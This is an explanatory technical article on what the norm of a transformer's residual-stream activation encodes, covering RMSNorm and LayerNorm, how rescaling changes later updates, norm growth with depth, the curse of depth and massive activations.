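# What the Norm of a Transformer's Residual-Stream Activation Encodes, and What Is Lost When Only the Direction Is Kept

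## What is the norm of an activation, and what does it mean to keep only the direction?

The norm of a residual-stream activation is the length of a transformer's vector for one token at one point in its computation. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each layer in turn then revises these vectors, and the network uses the final version of each to compute a score for every token that might come next.

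Like an arrow, such a vector has a length and a direction. Researchers who try to interpret language models often keep only the direction, because the network rescales each vector to a standard size before nearly every step of computation, which makes the length look like a by-product. But people use "keeping only the direction" for several operations that lose different information, and "magnitude" for several quantities.

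### The residual stream

Each layer of a transformer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token's vector on its own. Each sublayer computes an update and adds it to the token's vector, so after several layers the vector is the sum of its starting value (the token's embedding) and all the updates so far. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis of transformers around it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and much of the later work on interpretability uses their vocabulary.

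An activation, written h, is the whole residual-stream vector at one token and one layer. If h has d coordinates, its norm is

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²).

Dividing h by its norm gives the direction u, a vector of length 1, and therefore

h = ‖h‖ · u.

Writing h this way loses no information. It separates the norm, which is a single number, from the direction, which has d − 1 degrees of freedom. In Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, d is 4,096, so the norm is just one of the activation's 4,096 degrees of freedom. It could still matter, because it can carry information that the direction lacks.

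Although the residual stream is additive, doubling h at one layer does not necessarily double anything later on. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, points out that a change to h at one layer alters every later update through non-linear functions, including normalisation.

### What the sublayers receive

Most recent language models normalise with RMSNorm, short for root mean square layer normalisation:

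RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d).

Here g is a learned vector of gains, one for each coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Since RMS(h) equals ‖h‖/√d, the formula reduces to

RMSNorm(h) = √d · g ⊙ u.

The norm cancels out. If h doubles, RMS(h) doubles too, and the output stays the same. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) designed the operation with this property in mind, to help training rather than interpretation. They conjectured that the older LayerNorm helped networks train because it was insensitive to rescaling, and that its other step, subtracting the mean, was unnecessary.

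The factor √d is the same for every token, so it carries no information about any of them. Leaving it out can still hurt performance. When Zhang and Sennrich divided by the Euclidean norm alone in a recurrent English-to-German translation model, the model scored 20.7 on a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 22.4 with RMSNorm and 21.7 with no normalisation.

LayerNorm does slightly more:

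LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b.

Here μ is the mean of the coordinates, σ² is their variance, and b is a learned shift. The constant ε, about 10⁻⁵ according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), prevents division by zero. Implementations of RMSNorm usually put the same small constant under the root, as the definitions in *LEMON* (2023) do, so the cancellation is nearly exact.

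Subtracting the mean also removes part of the direction. The activations (1, 2, 6) and (4, 5, 9) point in different directions, but subtracting their means turns both into (−2, −1, 3), so LayerNorm gives the same output for both. A sublayer in a LayerNorm model therefore receives the direction of h − μ, which can differ from the direction of h. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, while the Pythia and Falcon models, which appear in several experiments on the norm, use LayerNorm.

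Where the network normalises is as important as how. The original transformer normalised after each addition, replacing h with Norm(h + F(h)), where F is the sublayer. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) contrasts this with the pre-norm arrangement, which replaces h with

h + F(Norm(h)).

In the original arrangement, the norm of h can vary only a little. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of either operation always lies on an ellipsoid fixed by the learned parameters. In a pre-norm transformer, only the sublayer receives the output of Norm. Nothing rescales h itself, so its norm can differ from token to token and from layer to layer. The question of what the norm encodes therefore applies mainly to pre-norm transformers, the usual kind today.

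Some models normalise twice. Google's Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm at the start and at the end of every attention and feed-forward block, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula for a recent model of the same type:

h + RMSNorm₂(F(RMSNorm₁(h))).

The outer operation, RMSNorm₂, normalises the update before it is added to h. In Trinity Large the gains of RMSNorm₂ start at 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, so every update has a norm of about √(d/L) at the start of training. The sum is not normalised, so h can still grow or shrink. Trinity Large also applies an RMSNorm to the final activation before the unembedding, the matrix that computes the logits (the scores for the next token).

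### Probes, autoencoders, steering

Three common tools work on activations, and the first is the linear probe. It is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from h, such as whether a review is favourable. Its score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h plus a constant.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a feature, which may correspond to a concept the network represents, and its weight as the feature's strength.

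Steering means changing an activation while the model runs, to move the output towards or away from some concept. The simplest way is to replace h with h + v, where v is a chosen vector.

All of these tools rely on the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions. Vardhan and Teja (2026) observe in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* that the usual statement of this assumption leaves open what the length is for.

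### Three quantities called magnitude

The word "magnitude" can refer to the norm of the whole activation, ‖h‖. It can also refer to the strength of one feature. If w is a feature direction of length 1 and θ is the angle between h and w, that strength is the projection

h · w = ‖h‖ cos θ.

An activation of norm 5 that points along w has a projection of 5 onto w, as does an activation of norm 10 at 60 degrees to w. A high projection can therefore come from close alignment with w or from a large norm. A researcher who reports that "the magnitude" of a feature predicts some behaviour has not shown anything about the norm.

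The third quantity is the typical scale of a layer, which is a property of the model rather than of any token. Naihin and Stambler (2026) report values for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B in *Size Doesn't Matter*, and Vardhan and Teja report them for Pythia-410M, a small research model. The last column of the table is the norm divided by √d, which is the size of a typical coordinate.

| Model and layer | Typical norm | Norm / √d |
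|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, layer 8 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-410M, layers 8–15 | 15–25 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 9 | 58 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 407 | 6.4 |

For the last row, Naihin and Stambler give 407 both as the norm of the activation and as the norm after subtracting their SAE's constant bias vector, though these two values can differ. They give 58 and 6.3 only as norms of the activation itself. The sevenfold rise within Qwen3-8B is therefore approximate, but it is too large for this ambiguity to matter much.

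A norm of 58 is ordinary at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B but would be unusually small at layer 27. Pooling layers can therefore make the norm correlate with almost anything that changes with depth, even if the norm does not distinguish tokens within a layer.

### What unit length preserves

Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, each standing for one feature. One token has the activation (3, 4) and another has (6, 8). Their norms are 5 and 10, and dividing each activation by its norm gives the same direction, (0.6, 0.8). The direction keeps the 3-to-4 ratio between the features but loses the fact that the second activation is twice as large as the first.

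Suppose a third token has the activation (3, 0). Its first feature is as strong as in (3, 4), but after scaling to length 1, that feature's value is 1 for this token and 0.6 for the other. Scaling to unit length preserves how features compare within a token but changes how one feature compares across tokens. Many uses of probes and SAEs depend on comparisons across tokens to find where a feature is strongest.

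### Four operations that go by the name of normalising

Dividing a whole dataset of activations by one constant loses no information about differences between tokens. It removes only the scale of the layer, which anyone can restore by multiplying by the constant. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Gemma Scope*, where they trained more than 400 SAEs on the Gemma 2 models. They found that raw norms could vary over several orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer, so they divided the activations by a fixed number chosen to make the mean squared norm 1. This let them reuse their training settings across layers and sites. After training, they folded the number into the SAE's weights so that users can feed it raw activations. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the constant would be about 7.9 and the new norms about 0.63 and 1.26, so the second activation would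 still be twice as long as the first.

Scaling each activation to length 1 for analysis replaces h with u by dividing each token's activation by its own norm. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two vectors, does this implicitly. The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), and the originals cannot be recovered from the scaled data without further knowledge of how they arose. The scaling does not change the model's own computation, so the information is lost only from the analysis.

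Scaling h to length 1 and storing the norm as an extra number loses nothing, because the pair (u, ‖h‖) contains everything in h. Naihin and Stambler tested an SAE of this kind, which they called "magnitude-bypass". It subtracts the bias vector, scales the remainder to length 1, describes that direction with dictionary features, and then multiplies the rebuilt direction by the original norm. Since the SAE reuses the original norm, any error in the rebuilt activation comes from the direction.

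A researcher can also *put a direction back into the network at a chosen length* by replacing h with r · u and letting the computation continue. If r equals ‖h‖, nothing changes. Other choices for r are the layer's average norm, the norm of another token, or a multiple of the original norm. Unlike the other three operations, this one can change what the model does, and anyone who wants to use the output of a direction-only tool inside the network must choose r. A poor choice can be far outside the usual range. For example, an activation of length 1 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B would be about 400 times shorter than usual, and the next update, which does not shrink with h, could swamp it.

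In a paper, "normalised activations" may refer to any of the first three. If it refers to division by a constant, the paper's results are not evidence that the norm is dispensable, because dividing by a constant preserves the relative differences in norm between activations.

### Three tests

Whether the norm "matters" is really three questions, and each calls for a different experiment.

To test whether a property can be decoded from the norm, such as how rare the token is, a researcher fits a predictor whose only input is ‖h‖, within one layer, and checks whether it does better than chance. Success shows that an observer can get information about the property from the norm, but it doesn't prove that the network uses that information.

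Testing whether the network uses the norm requires changing the norm while holding the direction fixed and seeing how the output responds. Naihin and Stambler took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts at each of three layers, exchanged either the norms or the directions within each pair, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. The two kinds of change are hard to compare because exchanging directions may move the activation further. Vardhan and Teja address this by matching the distances. Multiplying an activation h by a factor α moves it a distance of |1 − α| · ‖h‖, and rotating it by an angle θ moves it ‖h‖ · √(2(1 − cos θ)). For an activation of norm 20, a distance of 5 corresponds to rescaling the norm to 15 or 25, or rotating the activation by about 14 degrees. Matching distances is reasonable, but it may not be the only fair comparison, since rotating in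 a random direction may produce an activation unlike any that the model produces by itself.

Dropping the norm may lose no information if the direction already contains the same information. Suppose that in the two-coordinate example the second coordinate were always 4. The direction (0.6, 0.8) could then come only from an activation of norm 4/0.8 = 5, and the direction (0, 1) only from one of norm 4. More generally, if every activation has the same non-zero component c along some fixed direction w, then ‖h‖ = c / (u · w), and we can recover the norm from u if we know c and w. Real activations need not contain such a constant, so the test is to train one predictor on u alone and another on u together with ‖h‖, and compare them. The type of predictor matters because c / (u · w) is not a linear function of u, so a linear probe could fail to find a norm that the direction fully determines.

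## Can later layers tell how long an activation is?

In a pre-norm transformer, the next sublayer cannot detect an activation's length because normalisation removes it from the sublayer's input. The length still matters because the model adds the sublayer's update to the original, unnormalised activation. An update of a given size turns a short activation more than a long one, so the norm controls how much later layers can change what is already in the residual stream. After the first update, the activation's direction also depends partly on its original norm, and later layers could use that information.

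### Multiplying an activation by a constant

Suppose a researcher multiplies one token's activation h by a positive number α and leaves everything else alone. The next sublayer computes its update from Norm(h). Since Norm(αh) = Norm(h), apart from the small constant ε, it returns the same update f as before. The new activation is

αh + f = α(h + f/α).

The part in brackets is what the original activation would have become if the update had been α times smaller. The α in front multiplies the whole vector, so the next normalisation removes it, and the argument repeats at every later sublayer. To see this in general, let k be the rescaled activation divided by α, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be the remaining sublayers. Then k starts out equal to the original h, and each step is

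kₗ₊₁ = kₗ + Fₗ(Norm(kₗ)) / α.

Multiplying an activation by α is thus equivalent to leaving it as it was and dividing every later update at that position by α.

From the second step onwards, k points in a different direction than in a normal run, so the sublayers compute different updates. Dividing the updates recorded from a normal run by α therefore gives the correct update for the first step but not for later ones.

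The derivation also shows that only the ratio between an activation's length and the lengths of its updates matters. *u-μP* (2024), a scheme for choosing the scales of weights and activations in training, relies on this. It rescales the running sum and the updates together at each layer. This only multiplies the final activation by a constant, which the final normalisation removes, so the network computes the same function.

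### How far one update turns an activation

Take the activation h = (10, 0) and the update f = (0, 5). The result is (10, 5), which points 26.6° away from h. The same update has a different effect on longer and shorter versions of h:

| Activation before | Activation after | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (5, 5) | 45° |
| (10, 0) | (10, 5) | 26.6° |
| (20, 0) | (20, 5) | 14.0° |

The norm of an activation h works like the inverse of a step size in optimisation, which sets how far each update moves the solution. The larger the norm, the less an update f of a given size changes the direction of h. When f is at right angles to h, the direction turns by an angle whose tangent is ‖f‖/‖h‖.

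Updates at other angles can turn the activation slightly further. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, prove that the turn is at most arcsin(B/‖h‖), where B is the length of the longest update the sublayer can produce and is smaller than ‖h‖. For lengths of 5 and 10 the limit is 30°, which an update reaches by pointing partly backwards. They also limit the total turn over all the remaining layers. If S is the sum of the longest possible updates and ‖h‖ is greater than S, the total turn is at most

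90° × S / (‖h‖ − S).

The maximum angle by which an activation can turn shrinks toward zero as its norm grows. With S = 100, an activation of norm 1,000 can turn by at most 10°, and one of norm 10,000 by at most 0.9°.

Kim and colleagues found this while working on a practical problem with image generators. Textual Inversion teaches a generator a new concept, such as a particular dog, by training only one new token embedding. The trained embeddings often had norms above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary tokens. A prompt for a painting of the dog in a Santa hat might then produce the dog without the hat. Kim and colleagues propose fixing the norm at an ordinary value and training only the direction. In the text encoder, each block turned the long embeddings by 21.33° on average, compared with 33.52° for embeddings trained with the proposed method.

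The difference is in the predicted direction, but the norm may not explain all of it, because the two methods also produce embeddings that point in different directions. The difference is also small given that the starting norms differ roughly fifty-fold. This is probably because the first few updates make up most of an activation that starts out short, so its norm soon depends on them.

Real layers differ in how large their updates are relative to the activation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size of updates drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. The effect of multiplying an activation by α therefore depends on the layer where it happens and on how many updates follow.

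The same ratio appears in gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes. Adding a small vector of fixed length to h turns a long activation less than a short one, so the gradient passed back through the normalisation is proportional to 1/RMS(h). McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) checked this in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* by removing large coordinates one at a time from a token's activation. The gradient multiplied by the RMS stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. The norm can therefore influence what a network learns even where it makes little difference to the next sublayer's output.

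### Other tokens and the final scores

Tokens affect each other only through attention. Each token's activation supplies a key, which helps determine how much attention later tokens pay to it, and a value, which is the content they receive. The attention sublayer computes both from the normalised activation. So if a researcher doubles the norm of one token's activation at the start of a layer, that layer's attention sublayer gives every token the same update as before.

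The doubled activation then turns less than usual when its own update is added. Its direction is different from then on, and so are the keys and values that the next layer computes from it. This change in direction affects other tokens, but the length itself is never passed to them. If the doubling happens at the start of the last layer, only the prediction at that position can change, because no later attention sublayer exists to carry the effect to other tokens.

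After the last update, multiplying the activation h by any positive number has no effect on the logits of a pre-norm model, because the model computes them from Norm(h), which stays the same. Finding no effect from rescaling at this point therefore does not show that the norm was unimportant earlier.

Adding a vector to the final activation is different from multiplying the activation by a number. Entropy neurons, for example, can change the model's confidence by lengthening the activation along particular directions, so that the last normalisation shrinks all its other components.

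Rotating an activation changes the next sublayer's input, while rescaling it has no effect until a sublayer adds another update, so we would expect rotation to do more damage. Vardhan and Teja found this in Pythia models, where rotating activations raised the language-modelling loss by up to 42.9 times as much as rescaling them by the same distance.

### Activations that are far too short or too long

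By the same geometry, the next update can turn an activation much further if someone puts only its direction back into the network, at length 1. At layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, the typical norm is about 407. Suppose the next update has length 40 and is at right angles to the activation. It would turn an activation of typical norm by 5.6°, but one of length 1 by 88.6°, leaving a vector that consists almost entirely of the update.

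Some of the original content may survive, because the sublayer computed that update from the correct direction, but any content the sublayer did not copy into its update is nearly gone. Multiplying the activation by 1/407 has the same effect as making every later update at that position 407 times larger.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that to overwrite the current activation, a layer needs an update of about the same length. If the activation is the sum of 100 independent updates of length 1, its norm is about 10, so overwriting it would take an update of length about 10.

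Steering GPT-2 XL with very large vectors gives the opposite result. Adding a large multiple of a vector v to the first few tokens at layer 20 nearly fixes the predictions at those positions. Updates from later layers are tiny in comparison, and the final LayerNorm removes the overall scale, so the output is close to what v alone would produce. Later text can still make sense, because the other tokens receive only normalised versions of the huge activations and may attend to them only weakly.

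Large norms can also be a problem when a network trains with them from the start. In *SiameseNorm*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a pre-norm model of 1.3 billion parameters with an extra RMSNorm directly after the embedding, which raised the starting norm from about 2 to about 45. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.4. This change should have been harmless if length made no difference. However, the extra RMSNorm also gave all tokens the same starting norm, so the experiment does not show whether the higher average norm or the loss of variation between tokens made perplexity worse.

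### One update for activations of every length

A sublayer does not receive the activation's norm, so it cannot directly adjust its update to that norm. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that training therefore fits the size of each layer's updates to the norms typical at that layer. An update then changes an unusually long activation too little and an unusually short one too much. They call the weakening of updates to long activations an inhibitory effect and regard it as a flaw in the pre-norm design.

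Their alternative, the norm-agnostic network, stores the norm separately and multiplies every update by it, so that how far an update turns the activation no longer depends on the activation's length. The simplest version was unstable. Updates tend to point in roughly the same direction as the activation, especially early in training, so each layer multiplied the norm by more than 1 and the norm grew exponentially across layers. The version that worked removes the part of the update that points along the activation and sets the rest to a standard length. It then scales the result by a learned factor and by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation's direction.

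Figliolia and Millidge compared this design with ordinary transformers at five depths, from 18 to 40 layers. Each model had 900 million parameters and used 150 million of them for each token. The new design had lower training loss at every depth, and its advantage was largest in the deepest models. With 18 layers, it scored 51.7% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, while the ordinary transformer scored 50.8%. With 40 layers, the scores were 53.4% and 51.5%.

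Removing norm-dependent step sizes did not make the models worse, which suggests that transformers don't need them, at least at this size. But the new design also changes several other things, and it multiplies the final scores by the norm of the final activation. The norm therefore directly affects how confident the predictions are, which it does not do in an ordinary transformer.

Networks can also learn to reduce the influence of the norm without changing their design. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) studies transformers on a three-dimensional shape classification task where scale should not affect the answer. A network of normalised attention blocks with no residual stream easily learned to ignore scale. In a full transformer, the residual stream carried the scale forward, and the model learned to reduce its influence by producing attention updates longer than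 the activations they were added to.

This works because an update much longer than the activations turns them by similar angles. An update of length 100 at right angles to activations of norm 10 and 20 turns them by 84.3° and 78.7°, a difference of less than 6°, compared with more than 12° for an update of length 5.

### How the direction can reveal the length

Figliolia and Millidge write that a layer has no way of knowing the norm of its input. That is true if the only difference between two activations is a common factor. A component that is the same in every activation, like the constant second coordinate in the earlier example, makes the norm recoverable. Suppose that every activation at some layer has the form

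h = b + s·v,

where b is a fixed vector, v is a feature direction and s is the strength of the feature. As s increases, h becomes longer, but it also turns away from b. If b has length 4 and is at right angles to v, the tangent of the angle between h and b is s/4:

| s | Norm of h | Angle between h and b |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 36.9° |
| 6 | 7.2 | 56.3° |
| 12 | 12.6 | 71.6° |
| 24 | 24.3 | 80.5° |

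Normalisation preserves the angle, so a later layer can recover s, and with it the norm. The fixed vector b provides a reference length, like a ruler in a photograph that shows an object's size however much the picture is enlarged. The estimate of s becomes less precise as s increases. Doubling s from 3 to 6 changes the angle by 19.4°, but doubling it from 12 to 24 changes it by only 9°.

Multiplying the whole activation by α enlarges b along with everything else, so the angle stays the same and nothing computed from the normalised activation can recover α. If v is parallel to b, an increase in s can't be recovered either, because h becomes longer without changing direction.

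An update can also act as the fixed reference. In the example with f = (0, 5), the next sublayer receives the same input whether h is (5, 0), (10, 0) or (20, 0), but the one after that receives an activation turned by 45°, 26.6° or 14.0°, respectively. If the network can identify f, it can compute the length of h. The architecture allows this, but whether trained networks do it is an empirical question.

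Some models add a positional vector p, which represents a token's place in the text, to the token's embedding. This gives later layers a reference for the embedding's length, because lengthening the embedding makes p a smaller part of the sum. Kim and colleagues tested this in their image generator's text encoder by training a small classifier to identify a token's position from the first normalised activation. The classifier was 100% accurate on ordinary inputs. When they multiplied the embedding by factors of up to 16, accuracy fell rapidly once the norm exceeded the usual range, and it was close to zero on the long embeddings from Textual Inversion. Lengthening only the embedding changed the direction of the sum, so the first layer received different information. Multiplying the whole activation by α would have left the classifier's input unchanged.

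Theorists have made deliberate use of the difference between a common factor and a fixed reference. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, needed a way for a transformer to compare whole numbers calculated at different places in a text. Attention computes averages, so a count x at position i naturally appears as x/i. A count of 3 is 0.3 at position 10 and 0.06 at position 50, although both represent the same number. Their solution, the layer-norm hash, is

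φ(x, y) = LayerNorm(x, y, −x, −y),

where LayerNorm has no gains, shift or ε and scales its output to length 1. The network stores 1/i next to x/i and computes φ(x/i, 1/i). Both entries contain the factor 1/i, which normalisation removes, and the result is the same as φ(x, 1). At position 10 the input is (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1), at position 50 it is (0.06, 0.02, −0.06, −0.02), and both become approximately (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22).

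The value of x can still be recovered because its ratio to the second entry is unchanged. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the inner product of two hashes is exactly 1 if the numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so an attention head can use it to find a matching number. For 3 and 4, the inner product is about 0.997. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), which uses the same hash, proves that for different whole numbers up to T, the inner product is below 1 by at least 1/(4(T² + 1)²). With T = 100, this guaranteed gap is only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so finding a match requires high numerical precision.

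The construction also requires a change to the standard architecture. Ordinary pre-norm divides by the norm of the whole activation, including everything else stored in it. Merrill and Sabharwal instead let each sublayer normalise only the coordinates it selects, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes as masking out information that is irrelevant at that layer. In an ordinary transformer, the ratio between x and its reference is still present in the normalised activation, but a sublayer would have to compute it from two numbers that both shrink when something else in the activation grows. The hash proves that a transformer could store a quantity in this way, but it is not evidence that trained language models do so.

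### Where the result is only approximate

The constant ε prevents normalisation from removing the length completely. With RMSNorm, 4,096 coordinates and ε = 10⁻⁵, ε shrinks the output by about 0.05% for an activation of norm 6.3, the typical value at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. The reduction is about 2% at norm 1 and about 30% at norm 0.2. The effect is negligible for ordinary activations, but an activation rescaled to norm 1 is close to the range where it matters.

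*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) constructs transformers by hand for two simple tasks on strings of 0s and 1s, one of which is deciding whether the number of 1s is odd. The signal that separates the two answers gets weaker as the string gets longer. With ε = 0, normalisation fully restored the signal, and the prediction error did not depend on string length. With ε above zero, the error grew with length. Without normalisation, it approached 1 bit per string, which is no better than guessing. Proofs about pre-norm transformers may therefore need to exclude activations close to zero. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) assumes that activations stay a minimum distance from zero in order to prove how quickly a prompt's influence fades, and checks this assumption on the texts in the study.

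In models with LayerNorm, the relevant length is the norm after subtracting the mean. LayerNorm gives the same output for the activations (1, 2, 6) and (4, 5, 9). Their norms are 6.4 and 11.0, but both have length 3.7 once the mean is subtracted. The part of the norm due to the mean can therefore vary without changing the step size or anything else the network computes.

Some models, such as Gemma 2, normalise both the input and the output of a sublayer. The second normalisation acts only on the update, so the update still depends only on the normalised activation.

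The derivation fails for the original post-norm transformer, because each sublayer receives h without further normalisation. Doubling one token's activation would roughly double its attention scores with other tokens, so the length would affect the next sublayer's output. The normalisation after the addition would then reset the norm, leaving only the change in direction. This matters mainly for experiments that alter activations, since norms in such a model hardly vary on their own.

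A network with no normalisation can preserve information about length through to its output. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* proves this for a stack of attention layers without residual connections or biases. If multiplying all the inputs by c does not change the pattern of attention, it multiplies every output score by c. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, but the gaps between the scores grow with c, so the probability assigned to that answer also grows.

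## Why do norms grow with depth, and why are a few tokens so much larger?

Most of the variation in norm has little to do with what a text means. Norms grow from layer to layer because updates add more length than they remove. At a few positions, usually including the first token, an early layer writes a handful of very large coordinates, which make the activations there many times longer than those at neighbouring positions. At any one layer, the norms of the remaining tokens vary by only about a tenth in most of the models below.

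### Growth from layer to layer

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer in 2023 measurements on dozens of prompts. The rate is steady from layer 5 to layer 41, where the norm grows almost fivefold. At that rate, it would grow about eightfold over all 48 layers. The average excludes the first position, where the norm rises sharply in the early layers and then follows a different pattern from other positions.

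Simple theory also predicts growth, but with a different shape. If every update has the same length and a direction unrelated to the activation, the squared lengths add up, and the norm after k updates is proportional to √k. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives growth of this kind for pre-norm transformers. *ResiDual* (2023) uses a similar assumption to show that layer k changes a coordinate of the normalised activation by about 1/√k of its typical size. That is a half at layer 4 and a tenth at layer 100, so the deep layers of such a network all receive nearly the same input.

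If the embedding had the same length as one such update and each layer added one update, the norm would grow sevenfold over 48 layers, close to the total growth in GPT-2 XL. But it would grow fivefold in the first half of the network and only 1.4-fold in the second. With steady growth of 4.5% per layer, the norm nearly triples in each half.

Activation norms in GPT-2 XL keep growing at this rate because later layers add longer updates, and because these updates point partly along the activation. To lengthen an activation by 4.5%, an update at right angles to it must be 30% as long as the activation, while an update in the same direction need only be 4.5% as long. The model's updates would be too short to produce this growth if they were at right angles to the activation. Figliolia and Millidge noticed the same alignment in the models they trained.

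Later layers might write longer updates because their weights are larger, or because their inputs contain more features. Using random normalised vectors as inputs can separate these explanations, because the vectors are statistically the same at every layer. When GPT-2 XL's feed-forward sublayers received such vectors, their outputs still grew at the observed rate from layer 30 to layer 43. The matrices that attention heads use to read and write content also grew at about the same rate as the attention updates. So at least part of the growth comes from the weights. The test is imperfect because the random vectors activated about four times as many feed-forward neurons as real activations did and produced much longer outputs.

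The favoured explanation for such weights is that a pre-norm model can outweigh old content more easily than it can cancel it. Suppose a layer should erase the first coordinate from both (6, 8) and (12, 16). Both normalise to the same input, so the layer writes the same update to each. The update (−6, 0) erases the coordinate from the first activation but leaves half of it in the second. To outweigh old content, the layer can write new content at a larger size without matching the update to the norm. At 4.5% growth per layer, a component that later layers don't change loses half its share of the norm about every 16 layers.

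This is a conjecture, and some facts fit it poorly. In several models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm falls in the last two layers, so those layers must be cancelling part of the residual stream. Norms in the OPT and GPT-Neo models grow in a similar way even though their developers trained them with weight decay, a standard rule that penalises large weights by shrinking weights slightly at each training step. This might suggest that the growth is useful enough to outweigh the penalty. But training code often exempts the gains of LayerNorm from weight decay, and larger gains could produce longer updates without incurring the penalty.

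### Do deep layers lose influence?

An update of a given size changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one, so norm growth could leave deep layers with little effect. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) attributes this problem to pre-norm design. When a layer adds its update to the activation h, the derivative of its output with respect to h is the identity matrix plus a term from the update. Normalisation divides this second term by the size of h. If the norm keeps growing and the weights do not grow enough to compensate, the second term shrinks towards zero and the layer passes on its input almost unchanged. Sun et al. report that nearly half the layers in model families such as Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen are less effective than expected.

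The theorem behind this argument, as restated in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), treats activations and weights as independent Gaussian variables and assumes that activations grow exponentially. GPT-2 XL satisfies the growth assumption but not the rest. Growth weakens a layer's effect only if activations grow faster than that layer's updates. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward updates grow about as fast as the activations, so they can keep turning the activation by a similar angle, but the attention updates fall behind from about layer 30.

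This seems to happen in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model. The updates grew longer with depth, fastest in the last third of the network. But the directions of successive activations became more similar, so these longer updates turned the activation less.

Experiments that vary model depth give partial support. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, deeper models of the same width had larger variance at the last layer, and their individual layers were less useful and easier to swap with one another. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that pre-norm models stopped improving beyond 256 layers and were worse at 512. Neither result isolates the effect of the norm, because adding layers also changes many other things.

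A better test is to restrain the growth and see whether the deep layers recover. Sun et al. did this with LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the output of each normalisation by the square root of the layer's depth. It improved pre-training in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models with this scaling relied less on their later layers than ordinary models did. Predictions read from their intermediate layers stopped improving at an earlier layer.

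In the *LayerRoPE* experiments, LayerNorm Scaling and Peri-LN both deteriorated beyond 96 layers, well before ordinary pre-norm did. Peri-LN normalises both before and after each sublayer and, according to *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026), slows the growth of variance. Limiting the norm is evidently not enough to make deep layers useful, and the norm may be only one of several reasons they do so little.

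### How a token acquires a massive activation

A massive activation is a single coordinate with an extreme value. One definition requires an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median coordinate. Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, mostly the first token of a text and delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how they arise in Llama and Qwen models.

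The process starts with attention, because the first token can attend only to itself. An attention sublayer therefore applies the same linear map to this token in every text, and that map pushes the activation towards one particular direction. The identity of the token hardly matters. When Sun and colleagues put each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, 31,887 of them developed massive activations. The share was above 98% in all seven models they tested. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

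Delimiters reach the same direction through a different mechanism. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned gains of RMSNorm, so normalisation leaves them unusually large. In many early heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, as the first token must.

Next, an early feed-forward sublayer amplifies the result. In Llama models, this sublayer multiplies two linear functions of its normalised input x, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For the few coordinates that become massive, the update is approximately

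λ (s · x)²,

where s is a trigger direction of length 1 and λ is a large constant that differs between coordinates. Since x has length √d, this equals λ·d·cos²θ, where θ is the angle between x and s. With d = 4,096, an input with a cosine of 0.9 gives about 3,300λ, and an input with a cosine of 0.05 gives about 10λ. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed ratios. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the trigger further, to one coordinate of the sublayer's input. Massive activations appear once its value is high enough or, in some models, low enough.

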